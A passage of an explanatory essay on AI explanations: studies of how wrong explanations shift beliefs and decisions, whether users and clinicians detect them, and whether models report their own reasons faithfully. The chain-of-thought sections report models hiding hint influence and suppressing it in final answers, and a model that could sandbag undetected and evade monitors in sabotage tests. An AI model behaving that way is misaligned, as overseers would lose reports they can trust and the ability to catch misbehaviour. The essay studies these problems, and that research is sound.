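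Participants also wrote mock social media posts. Arguments against a conspiracy theory greatly improved these posts, but arguments for one had little effect on them. People became more inclined to believe a false theory, but not much more inclined to spread it. The route experiment suggests the opposite can happen too, since people changed their choices even though they could see the correct travel times. In the Karlsruhe experiment, people could follow correct advice every time and still end up with a worse understanding.

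Some harms are also easier to undo than others. After the misleading conversations, Costello and colleagues had a model rebut the false claims in a further conversation. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to below where it had started. One participant began 49% confident that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour. That confidence rose to 99% after the misleading conversation and fell to 10% after the correction. But the correction came immediately, from researchers who knew that the model had misled people.

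A correction can't always undo an action. If the lender admits its mistake, the borrower will stop blaming her job changes, but the other employer may have already hired someone else. Weakened competence is harder to correct because a person who gets the right answers has little cause to suspect her reasons. Telling her that one explanation was wrong also may not correct a general rule she has drawn from many explanations.

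A false belief interferes with a person's agency only if she relies on it. A changed action means that one choice has already gone wrong, while weakened competence can affect many later choices and whether she recognises a decision worth contesting. Weakened competence may therefore be the most serious of the three harms for agency, but it has the least evidence behind it. In the Karlsruhe results, participants with wrong explanations still got better at the task but seem to have missed some of the understanding they could have gained, so even "lost competence" is too strong a term.

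### Decisions with more at stake

Judging headlines on a screen is very different from choosing a treatment or accepting a loan. People may readily change their rating of a headline they don't care about, yet be stubborn about their own medicine. With a serious decision, they could also take a few days, look for other sources or ask a friend. Participants in a study may go along with the AI system because they think the researchers expect it.

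Some evidence partly answers this objection. Spitzer and colleagues paid four pence for every correctly classified building, so participants had a reason to be accurate, though the whole bonus came to less than a pound. Wrong explanations still reduced their accuracy while they had help. Costello and colleagues let people choose the theory they discussed, which makes indifference a less likely explanation, and used much newer models than GPT-3. But they deliberately chose beliefs that people were unsure about, which are probably easier to change than firm ones.

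Newer systems may also be harder to use for deliberate persuasion of this kind. In the experiments by Costello and colleagues, GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote conspiracy theories. Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments cut the rise in belief to 4.6 points. Both results are weak evidence about honest mistakes, because a model that refuses to mislead people on purpose can still give them a wrong reason by accident.

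Short experiments could also underestimate the harm. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that months of wrong explanations might entrench a misunderstanding more firmly than 15 minutes can, but nobody in these experiments received them for that long. None of the experiments measured a medical, legal or financial decision with real consequences, so the size of the effect on such decisions is unknown. People have a reason to check an explanation when the stakes are high, but they may not be able to. The borrower cared a great deal about her loan but couldn't see the formula.

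## Whether decision makers can detect a wrong explanation

The borrower and the loan officer can each catch an error that the other can't. The borrower can compare "you missed two payments" with her bank statements, but she can't learn from her own records whether the lender's formula counts job changes. The loan officer may be able to look up the formula but can't look up whose payments were missed.

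Many people who ask for an explanation can't detect either kind of wrong explanation, because people who need an explanation often don't know enough to judge it.

### Trusting an expert

Philosophers studied this problem in human experts well before chatbots. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), John Hardwig argued that a person can have good reason to believe something without having any of the evidence for it, if she has good reason to think that someone else does. He described a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done the whole experiment alone, so even they had to take much of their result on trust. Hardwig concluded that a layperson who insists on thinking everything through herself can be less rational than one who defers to an expert, because her reasoning will rest on poorer evidence.

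In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), Alvin Goldman asked how a novice can decide which of two disagreeing experts to trust. He listed five things the novice could go by: the experts' arguments, the opinions of other experts, credentials from people who can judge expertise, signs of bias or self-interest, and the experts' past record.

Goldman saw problems with several of these. A novice usually can't judge the arguments, because they depend on claims she can't check. She may notice that one expert answers every objection quickly and smoothly, but that can also come from practice in debating. The agreement of other experts counts only if they formed their opinions at least partly on their own. If a guru has a thousand followers who would believe whatever he said, their agreement adds nothing to his word. Past record is more promising, because some expert claims become easy to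 check later. For example, a novice who can't follow an astronomer's calculation of an eclipse can still see whether the eclipse happens on the predicted day.

Most of these signs are hard to use with a language model. It can write just as smoothly when it is wrong as when it is right, and asking it twice doesn't produce independent answers, because both come from the same training. Its past record is easier to measure than a human expert's, since researchers can give it thousands of test questions. But if it is right 75% of the time, a user can't tell from that figure whether her answer is among the 25% that are wrong.

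### Answers that are easier to check than to find

Judging an answer sometimes takes far less knowledge than producing it, so the problem is not hopeless. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes a while by hand, but anyone told that they are 83 and 97 can confirm it in a minute, even without knowing how to find factors. A proof that took years to discover may have steps that a patient reader can check one by one. A lawyer may need hours to find a precedent for her case, but she can quickly look up whether the one a chatbot cited exists.

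Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld have suggested that explanations help most when people can use them to confirm or reject an answer, according to *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026). On this view, whether readers can test an explanation matters more than how much it reveals. A list of the inputs that mattered most to the lender's formula may reveal a good deal, but the borrower can't test it.

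### Rejecting wrong advice

Researchers usually compare how often people reject wrong advice in two groups, one that saw an explanation and one that saw only the advice. They seldom ask people directly whether an explanation is wrong. An explanation that argues for wrong advice will usually contain a mistake or leave something out, but people may also reject the advice for reasons of their own.

Mishra and colleagues recruited 240 adults in Germany and Austria who had experience buying or assessing used cars but weren't professionals. Each looked at 16 real listings and decided whether the asking price was reasonable or too high, with advice from the language model GPT-5.1. Three car experts had determined the correct answers, and the advice was right for 75% of the listings. Half of the participants got explanations with the advice. Separately, half saw only the model's overall verdict,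 while the other half also saw one verdict based on the photographs alone and another based on the specifications alone.

| What participants saw | Accepted right advice | Rejected wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 69.9% | 40.0% |
| Explanation | 74.6% | 37.7% |
| Overall verdict only | 69.8% | 41.9% |
| Overall and separate verdicts | 74.7% | 35.8% |

People accepted correct advice more often when it came with explanations, but they still accepted most of the wrong advice. The share of wrong advice they rejected fell from 40.0% without explanations to 37.7% with them, which could be due to chance. Only 16 of the 64 listings in the pool came with wrong advice, so the experiment could also have missed a modest change in either direction.

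Explanations nevertheless led to better decisions overall, which is easy to see from the arithmetic:

correct decisions = 0.75 × right advice accepted + 0.25 × wrong advice rejected

Participants were right 62.4% of the time without explanations and 65.4% of the time with them. They did better with explanations because they trusted a mostly reliable system more, but they were no better at spotting its mistakes. Someone who accepted every piece of advice without looking at the cars would have been right 75% of the time, well above the average in any group. When participants overruled the system, they replaced right advice with a wrong answer more than twice as often as they corrected wrong advice.

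The separate verdicts also made people more trusting, but this time the drop in how often they rejected wrong advice was statistically significant. If the percentages in the table held for a system that was right only half the time, showing the separate verdicts would bring no benefit. People would make about 56% of decisions correctly without them and 55% with them.

The whole effect came from listings where the photographs and the specifications led to the same verdict. For these, seeing the separate verdicts cut the rejection of wrong advice from 37.5% to 25.0%. When the verdicts disagreed, seeing them made no difference to what people did. Participants seem to have treated agreement as confirmation, although both verdicts came from the same model and so were not independent. Agreement also did not make the advice more likely to be right, because the researchers had chosen the listings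 so that the advice was right 75% of the time whether the verdicts agreed or not.

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) varied how persuasive the explanations were meant to be. The 320 participants judged either whether a person earned more than a certain income or whether a student would pass a course. A quarter saw only GPT-4o's prediction, and the rest also saw an explanation that was neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive. Participants learned the correct answer after each of the 20 cases, so they had some chance to find out when the system was wrong.

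None of the explanations significantly changed accuracy, but neutral explanations made people follow the predictions more often. The extremely persuasive ones had a smaller effect, perhaps because their exaggerated language put people off.

Marusich and colleagues compared reliance on right and wrong predictions to find out why more reliance hadn't brought more accuracy. People who saw only predictions were noticeably more willing to follow the right ones than the wrong ones. With explanations, reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison, so it is weaker evidence than their main result. In the used-car experiment, acceptance rose by 4.7 percentage points for right advice and 2.3 for wrong advice, though that difference could also be chance. Neither experiment provides any evidence that explanations helped people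 find mistakes, but whether explanations made them worse at it is unsettled.

### Clinicians and a biased system

The participants in these experiments weren't experts, and a professional might notice a bad reason in her own field. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a study in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in December 2023. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read written case descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with respiratory failure, then judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

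The clinicians first assessed two cases without help. According to Physician's Weekly, they then saw three cases with predictions from a standard AI model and three with predictions from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. For example, one biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians also saw explanations, which were coloured maps on the X-rays that marked the areas the model had used.

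These maps should have made the bias fairly easy to detect. For the biased model, they marked signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density. The explanations were therefore faithful and showed that the model had a bad reason for its prediction.

AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, a report from a radiology news site, gives the figures needed to separate the effect of the bias from the effect of the explanations:

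| Help from an AI model | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|
| None | 73.0% |
| Standard model, no explanation | 75.9% |
| Standard model with explanation | 77.4% |
| Biased model, no explanation | 61.7% |
| Biased model with explanation | 63.9% |

The biased predictions alone lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Clinicians who also saw the maps did 2.2 points better than those who didn't, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The nine-point drop between the first and last rows therefore can't be attributed to the biased explanations. They did no visible harm, but they also didn't provide the protection regulators had hoped for when calling for explanations.

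Jabbour pointed out that a clinician must understand both the explanation and what it is meant to communicate. A coloured patch over a collarbone shows which area influenced the model's prediction, but the clinician has to infer that the model was estimating the patient's age. Two thirds of the participants didn't know that AI models could be systematically biased according to patients' demographics, so they had little reason to look for this. A clearer message, such as "this prediction depends mainly on the patient's age", might have worked better, but the study didn't test one.

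The clinicians took part between April 2022 and January 2023, so the results are more than three years old. They concern image-reading models with coloured maps and don't show how doctors would respond to the written explanations that language models now produce. A later review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% without help to 87.7% with an AI model's predictions. Adding maps of the important areas raised it to 88.5%, but this further increase wasn't significant. Most of the gain again came from the predictions, but the model was helpful on the whole, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether doctors can catch a biased one. The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias.

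### Explanations that people hardly read

People can't find a mistake in an explanation they haven't read. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) came across this problem by accident while studying trust in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* They asked participants to predict whether university students would finish their degrees or drop out. Participants made a first choice, saw an AI system's suggestion, and then made a final choice. Most also saw an explanation of which facts about the student had mattered. In 44.8% of cases, participants spent less than five seconds on the explanation.

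In one of the explanations, Spillner and colleagues hid an instruction to choose the wrong option. Of the participants who received it and had passed an ordinary attention test, 87% missed it. The researchers later thought they had hidden the instruction too well. It also came with the easiest case, in which the system agreed with everyone's first choice, so participants had little reason to read on.

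The 283 participants in the analysis weren't simply careless. Their accuracy rose from 65.5% on the first choice to 72.3% on the final one, and quick answers were no less accurate than slow ones. But when the system agreed with their first choice, they took only about half as long to make their final decision. People therefore seem to focus on explanations mainly when the system disagrees with them. If so, they are particularly likely to miss a wrong reason for a right answer.

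### Explanations tied to evidence

Explanations that point to something people can inspect for themselves might produce better results. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people saw an AI system's verdicts on eight claims from fact-checking websites. Half of the verdicts were wrong. For each claim, participants had up to five minutes to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research. They could always open two documents on which the system had based its verdict with one click.

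One group got explanations that justified the verdict by quoting or summarising parts of the documents. Another got explanations of the system's certainty that pointed to passages that agreed with the claim or conflicted with it. A third group saw only the verdict and the system's certainty as a percentage.

People used wrong verdicts 39.5% of the time with the first type of explanation, 32.1% with the second and 35.5% with none. These differences weren't statistically significant, so the explanations didn't measurably increase or reduce overreliance. Earlier studies might have led one to expect an increase.

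Warren and colleagues attribute this result largely to the documents. Participants cited evidence more often than any other basis for their decisions, and 64% of them opened both documents for every claim. In earlier studies that Warren and colleagues cite, only 10% to 28% of people clicked on links to outside sources, and only about 7% did for health questions. Putting the evidence on the same screen probably helped, although a fact-checking task also encourages people to look at evidence.

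However, every group in the experiment had the documents, so the results can't show how much the evidence protected people. Participants could also choose "do more research" without having to do any, which made it easy to turn down a verdict. Their rejection rates are therefore not comparable with those of the people who had to judge car prices.

The experiment also found that explanations partly replaced checking. Of the participants without explanations, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that received explanations. Reading less is sensible if the explanation gives a fair summary, but otherwise the reader has skipped the reading that would have revealed the problem.

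That is why Warren and colleagues warn that selective evidence could be highly persuasive even if every quotation is accurate. For example, one of their claims was that a windmill could spin until it fell apart without ever producing as much energy as had gone into building it. This came from a real passage about badly placed windmills, which added that a windmill on a good site could repay the energy in three years or less. If an explanation quoted only the first part, its wording would match the source, so the reader would have to find the original and read further to discover the omission.

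A citation can therefore pass a quick check and fail a more thorough one. Checking that a document exists takes seconds, and finding the quoted words takes perhaps a minute. Deciding whether the words support the conclusion requires reading the surrounding text, and deciding whether the document is right may require a second source or an expert. In this experiment, Warren and colleagues spared participants most of that last step by telling them to treat all the documents as reasonably reliable. They also removed the names of the sources, so some participants tried to guess a source's quality from its style. Several took statistics as a good sign, although a false explanation can contain them too.

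### What checking takes and what it costs

Whether someone can check an explanation depends largely on whether she has an independent source, enough time, and some knowledge of the subject, and on whether the explanation's claims are small enough to test.

Agreement between two sources is informative only if they can go wrong separately. Suppose two systems each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 75% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. Both are right in about 56% of cases and both are wrong in about 6%, so when they agree, they are right 90% of the time. If the second system merely repeats the first, they always agree but are still right only 75% of the time. Someone who sees only the matching answers can have no way to tell whether the systems are independent. The borrower might order reports from two credit agencies and find the missed payments in both, because the same card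 company supplied data to both. Her bank statements are a better check, but she has to find them, and she gives up some privacy if she shows them to somebody else.

Time is a bigger constraint on checking explanations at work than it seems in experiments. The participants in Warren's study took about 30 minutes on average, including the instructions and questionnaires, or under four minutes for each claim, with the evidence already on the screen. A loan officer who spent three minutes checking each of 50 applications a day would need two and a half hours. In an editorial about the clinician study, quoted by AuntMinnie, Rohan Khera and colleagues wrote that the usual time pressures on clinicians are likely to compound errors from trusting an automated system.

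Reading an explanation takes time, even without checking it. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 95 people to judge whether tutors had praised students effectively. Participants took about six or seven seconds per answer when they saw only the AI system's verdict, and ten to thirteen when they also saw an explanation. The explanations did not significantly improve accuracy. The extra seconds add up in a job that consists of such judgements.

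It can therefore be reasonable not to check. A rough value for a check is:

value of a check = chance that the answer is wrong × chance that the check reveals it × loss avoided

If one answer in 20 is wrong, a check finds half of the mistakes, and a mistake costs $2,000, then checking an answer saves $50 on average. If a better system is wrong only once in 100 answers, the same check saves $10. As systems improve, people have less reason to check each answer, so any remaining mistake is more likely to get through. The loss may also fall on somebody else, as when a loan officer saves time by not checking an answer and wrongly refuses a borrower.

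Knowledge of the subject helps, but it can also make people reject good advice. In the used-car experiment, participants who knew more about cars were better at rejecting wrong advice. The tutoring experiment compared 47 trained tutors with 48 people recruited online. When the AI system gave a wrong verdict without an explanation, the tutors answered wrongly 66% of the time and the online recruits 76%. When it gave a wrong verdict with a written explanation, these figures rose to 75% and 80%.

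Trusting the system didn't cause all of these errors, since both groups got slightly more than half of the same kind of cases wrong even without AI advice. Across the whole experiment, 71% of the tutors' answers were correct, compared with 75% of the others'. The tutors often overrode correct advice, much as models that had become more suspicious of false premises also objected to true ones. Their average age was 22, so the result may not apply to people with decades of experience. But it suggests that someone with a little expertise can confidently overrule a system without becoming more accurate.

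Small claims are easier to test than large ones, but dividing an explanation into small claims creates more work. If one of ten claims is false, a reader who checks two at random will miss it four times out of five. Even a reader who checks every claim may not discover what the explanation left out, as the half-quoted passage about windmills shows.

Since this checking is too demanding for many individual users, an organisation could do some of it for them. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, argue that researchers should put less effort into explaining opaque models after the fact and more into verifying their output. They want qualified experts to test predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, and to certify systems that do well. This would give users two items on Goldman's list, an expert assessment and a past record, without requiring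 them to interpret a coloured map of an X-ray. A certificate would help a patient decide whether to rely on a system at all, but she couldn't use it to tell whether a particular answer was wrong.

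## Whether an AI system can report its own reasons accurately

A person who can't check an answer herself may ask the chatbot to account for it. A New York lawyer did this in 2023 after ChatGPT gave him court cases that didn't exist. He asked whether one of them was real, and ChatGPT replied that it was and that legal databases listed it. Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, uses this episode to warn against treating a model's remarks about its own output as inside information. His argument runs roughly as follows:

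1. A language model writes an answer by predicting one piece of text after another.
2. If someone then asks for an explanation, the model writes it in the same way, with the request added to the text it continues.
3. A true account of how the answer arose would have to draw on facts about the process, such as the training data, the model's parameters (the numbers set by training) or the values it computed along the way.
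4. If the model can't draw on those facts while it writes the explanation, the explanation can't report them.

Sarkar argues that an AI system's explanation of its answer is another output, with no more authority than the answer. He calls such explanations "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they are supposed to describe. Asking for the answer and the explanation together may improve the answer, he argues, but the explanation still has no connection to the mechanism that produced the answer.

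The first two steps alone show that a stated reason need not describe what produced the answer. Sarkar's stronger claim, that models cannot explain themselves, depends on the condition in step 4, which I don't think he establishes. In most current chatbots, values the model computed for earlier words remain available when it processes later words. Some information about how the model produced its answer could therefore reach the explanation, but experiments are needed to determine whether it does.

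Training gives a separate reason to doubt an AI system's reports of its own reasons. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that training scores this reasoning by the answer it leads to. The reasoning can therefore score well without accurately describing the model's processing.

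### A sum and its explanation

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) directly compares a model's explanation with its computation. It traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. It describes two parallel paths that together gave 95. One estimated the sum, and the other worked out its last digit.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the method that schools teach: add the ones, carry the 1, add the tens. That method works, but the tracing showed that the model had used a different one. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people had written, but had to find its own way of doing it.

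In another test, the model had to find the cosine of a large number, which it couldn't easily calculate. When given a suggested answer, it sometimes worked backwards and wrote intermediate steps that would lead there. On an easier problem, the square root of 0.64, its written steps did match the computation. The same model can therefore give a faithful account of one problem and an invented account of the next, and both read equally well. These case studies show what can happen, but not how often. Even on short prompts, the method captures only a fraction of the computation, and a person needs a few hours to make sense of the result.

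### Testing with hints

A cheaper test works without looking inside the model:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again, adding a hint that points to a particular wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours C.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether its written reasoning acknowledges the hint.

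The result is a rate:

faithfulness rate = switches where the reasoning acknowledges the hint ÷ all switches

If 30 answers switch and the reasoning mentions the hint in 12 of them, the rate is 40%. The rate excludes answers that don't switch, because the hint may not have influenced them.

Anthropic published the best-known study of this kind in 2025, using six types of hint. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), the unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than the faithful kind, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. When further training rewarded models for exploiting hints, they did so more often but admitted it less than 2% of the time.

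Young repeated the test on 12 models whose parameters are public, with 498 questions and more than 10,000 switched answers. The rates at which models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% and were only weakly related to model size. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hint in 74.8% of cases, nearly twice the earlier figure. Young gives three likely reasons: the new hints were more explicit, the model may have changed since the first study, and the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement.

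The choice of judge matters greatly. Young scored the same responses in two ways. In one, the model Claude Sonnet 4 decided whether the reasoning depended on the hint. In the other, a keyword search accepted any response with a telltale phrase, such as "the professor believes", and a panel of three models judged the rest.

| What the hint consisted of | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to keywords and panel |
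|---|---|---|
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The answer the automatic grader expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer obtained by unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The professor's row probably shows the difference between mentioning a hint and admitting its influence. A model can write that a professor favours C, say it will work the problem out itself, and then give other reasons for choosing C. The keyword search counts that as an acknowledgement, but a stricter judge may not. Nobody checked either method against human judgements, so we can't say which column is more accurate.

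Another of Young's results matters more to ordinary users, who often read only the final answer. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and zero. Young takes this gap as a sign that models suppress mention of the hint. The gap could also come from ordinary shortening, since a final answer leaves out most of the reasoning, but either way the reader doesn't learn about the hint.

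### Whether leaving something out is unfaithful

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object that hint tests do not distinguish unfaithful explanations from incomplete ones. A model's computation is spread over a huge number of simultaneous operations, so any account in sentences has to omit something. They support their objection with three kinds of evidence, mostly from small models.

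First, they took reasoning that had failed the hint test and replaced it with three dots. This changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% of cases in one. The reasoning had therefore contributed to those answers, even though it didn't mention the hint. Second, a causal analysis showed that unmentioned hints influenced the answer partly by changing the written reasoning.

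These results show that such reasoning contributes to the answer, but I doubt that this makes it faithful. Suppose a loan officer's manager hints that he wants an application refused. The officer then searches the file for weaknesses, finds some and refuses because of them. Her written reasons contributed to the refusal, but without the hint she would have written different ones. Barez and colleagues think an explanation should include the causes that were critical to the result, though not every computation, and a hint that reversed the answer seems to be one of those causes.

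Their third piece of evidence comes from asking repeatedly. With a professor's hint, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts by Google's Gemma 3 4B mentioned the hint came close to 90%. But "at least one" rises quickly with the number of attempts. If each attempt had a chance *p* of mentioning the hint, independently of the others, then

chance of at least one mention in 16 = 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁶

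and a *p* of only 13% would already give about 89%. Questions differ, so this isn't an estimate of Gemma's true rate. It does show that a model can score near 90% on this measure and still leave the hint out of most of its explanations, and a patient or borrower usually sees just one. For hints hidden in metadata or in visual marks, extra attempts made little difference.

Zaman and Srivastava don't claim that all written reasoning is faithful, and Barez and colleagues want people to keep using it for communication and monitoring. They disagree mainly about how much it proves when the written reasoning omits a hint. Many researchers treat the reasoning as accurate. Barez and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 recent papers that use chains of thought, and it classified 21.7% as relying on the reasoning as a true account of the model's processing, including 14 of the 35 papers on medical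 AI.

### Reading the reasoning to catch misbehaviour

A model's written reasoning can reveal a great deal even when it is incomplete. If a model writes that it is going to cheat on a test, a reader can step in without knowing what else happened inside the model. Researchers use the term "monitorability" for how well a reader can detect what a model is doing from its written reasoning.

Newer models don't necessarily report their reasons more accurately. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, reports that the model's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what appears in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. In adversarial tests, it could underperform on purpose without being detected, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI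 found no sign that it hid reasoning inside unrelated text.

The evidence comes largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed Astra to evade monitoring, so it concerns what Astra *can* do. OpenAI also found Astra less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions. These findings are OpenAI's account of its own product, though the unfavorable ones are easier to believe because they go against its interest. OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought.

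### Checking reports against internal states

Some researchers now compare what a model reports with what happens inside it. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) set up a test where they knew the right explanation in advance. They trained Qwen3-32B, an open model, to choose products on behalf of 100 invented characters. Each character had a hidden formula much like the lender's, with five weights. One character might care a lot about a washing machine's noise and little about its price. The training examples included only the choices, not the weights. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the model how heavily it had weighted each feature.

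They measured agreement by correlation, where 1 is perfect and 0 is none:

| Stage of training | Choices against the hidden weights | Reported weights against the model's choices |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| Later | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The model already chose well at the earlier stage but described its choices badly. By the later stage it described them accurately, although nobody had trained it to. Those accurate descriptions count against the strong reading of Sarkar's title, because the weights were random and the model couldn't have guessed them from common sense. But good decisions don't guarantee accurate self-reports. Smaller versions of the model learned to choose about equally well and never reported the learned weights accurately.

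A model's report may be accurate only by coincidence, because the model could learn the right description separately from the process it describes. *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (2026) also discusses this worry. To investigate it, Atkinson and colleagues compared the trained components that mattered most when the model chose with those that mattered most when it reported. In 32 pairs of models, the overlap averaged 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones, on a scale where 1 means the same pattern. This suggests that the accurate reports relied on some of the same components as the choices.

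The method can't yet confirm that an individual explanation is accurate. The scores of the two groups overlapped, and Atkinson and colleagues say that a low score is not strong evidence that a report is wrong. They also tested formulas with five weights, which are much simpler than a diagnosis. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) took another new approach. It tracked internal states alongside visible reasoning and found that the two develop more similarly when the reasoning is faithful.

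Researchers dispute whether any of this is introspection. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that a test of introspection must be impossible to pass from the input alone. They re-examined experiments in which models had seemed to predict labels derived from their own internal states, and found that simple classifiers given only the input did as well. In other experiments, models had seemed to detect when researchers altered their internal states. Singh and colleagues added trials in which only the prompt was unusual, and four open models often reported tampering in those trials too. The models may have been detecting that something was unusual without distinguishing an altered internal state from an odd prompt.

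*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) altered internal states while keeping the visible text fixed, and identified internal components that influence whether a model reports a change and where it locates the change. This is a causal link between state and report, but it is much simpler for a model to report that something changed at a certain position than to report why it recommended a treatment. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence on models' privileged access to their own states mixed, which seems right.

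### People misreport their reasons too

It may be unfair to expect a model to report its reasons accurately when people often can't. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people often have little direct access to the causes of their judgements. In one of their studies, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair furthest to the right. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked. Nisbett and Wilson thought people explain their own behaviour largely by drawing on common theories about why someone would act that way.

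Language models do something very similar. Barez and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which researchers put the correct option in the same position in every example in a prompt. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose the option in that position for new questions, and their explanations didn't mention the position. The model that claimed to carry the 1 also gave the explanation anyone would expect.

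The complaint that models lack reliable insight into themselves applies to people as well. But when we accept a person's reasons, we rarely rely on her insight alone, so it helps to ask what others can do with her account.

*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) describes how American law has kept expert agencies answerable to judges who don't share their expertise, by requiring agencies to keep records, give reasons and make clear who is responsible. None of this depends on officials knowing their own reasons. If an agency's stated reason doesn't fit its record, a court can set the decision aside, even if the official sincerely believed the reason. A court can do much less with a model's account of itself. The model can't be punished for a false answer, so responsibility has to fall on someone else, as it did in the New York case, where the court sanctioned the lawyers.

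Colleagues can hold a person to the reason she gives, even if it was not her real one. Suppose a loan officer says she refused an applicant because he had missed two payments, when in fact his manner irritated her. If she approves the next applicant with two missed payments, a colleague can point out the inconsistency. She may then change one of the decisions or start to follow the rule she claimed, so that the misreported reason becomes a real one. A chatbot, by contrast, may have no record of the reason it gave in an earlier conversation, and its developer may replace it with a new version next month. An organisation can provide some of the continuity that a chatbot lacks. For government, Caputo proposes a file on each AI system, covering its purpose, testing, monitoring and versions.

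A patient can ask her doctor what the diagnosis is based on, see the test results and complain to a professional body if the doctor concealed something. The doctor may be wrong about what first suggested the diagnosis, but the notes and results exist independently of his memory. When a chatbot gives its reasons, the only evidence for them may be more text from the same chatbot.

A developer can sometimes learn more about a model's real reasons than a hospital can about a doctor's. In the hint test, researchers repeat a question with one detail changed, and the model doesn't remember the first version. They can do this thousands of times. Nobody can test a doctor this way, or trace a doctor's thoughts as closely as Anthropic traced the model's addition. The patient can't run most of these checks herself, but she can ask the model again in a new conversation without revealing which answer she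 hopes for.

### When an unfaithful reason is still useful

The explanation about carrying the 1 was false as a report of how the system got its answer, but it is a valid proof that 36 and 59 make 95. Anyone who knows how to add can follow it, and its validity doesn't depend on who or what produced it. An unfaithful reason can be useful when the question is about the world, because the reader can judge it as an argument.

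Sarkar accepts this, despite his paper's title. He points out that when a system writes a spreadsheet formula, the user mostly needs to know what the formula does, and hardly ever how the model came to write it. He also notes that people's everyday explanations rarely mention the workings of the brain and still serve their purpose. He would have chatbots state that they can't explain their own behaviour, and then offer arguments for and against their answer for the user to think through.

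Judging an argument on its merits includes looking for what it leaves out, such as the unquoted part of the passage about windmills. If a hint or the user's own opinion settled the answer in advance, the model may have gathered evidence for only one side, so the reader needs to look for evidence against the conclusion or ask someone else to.

This approach fails when the question is about the system itself. If the borrower wants to know why the lender's software refused her, "you change jobs too often" doesn't answer her question unless the software refused her for that reason, even if it is a good reason not to lend to her.

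## What immunity from error would require

Immunity here means never giving an inaccurate explanation, which requires more than accurate self-reporting. A chatbot that always reported its own reasons correctly could still wrongly tell the borrower that she had missed two payments. The word "immunity" can also refer to very different properties, including one that even a one-line program can have.

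### Four senses of immunity

1. *Low error rate.* The system rarely makes a false statement, perhaps one in a thousand.
2. *Abstaining immunity.* The system never makes a false statement, but it may decline to answer.
3. *Full immunity.* The system never makes a false statement, and it answers every question that a competent person could answer.
4. *Known immunity.* Somebody has established that the system has one of the properties above.

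A system with full immunity also has abstaining immunity, and any system with abstaining immunity has an error rate of zero. A system could have any of these properties without anyone being able to tell.

A program that replies "I don't know" to everything never states a falsehood because it always abstains, and anyone can verify this by reading its single line of code. But the program is useless to a patient, and a European lender that relied on it would violate the right to an explanation that the claimant CK won in court. Knowing that a system never states a falsehood therefore tells us little unless we also know how often it answers.

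Avoiding false statements is not quite enough for immunity from error. A program that replied "Water contains hydrogen" to every question would never state a falsehood. But as an answer to "Why did the lender refuse me?", that sentence names the wrong cause, so it is an inaccurate explanation.

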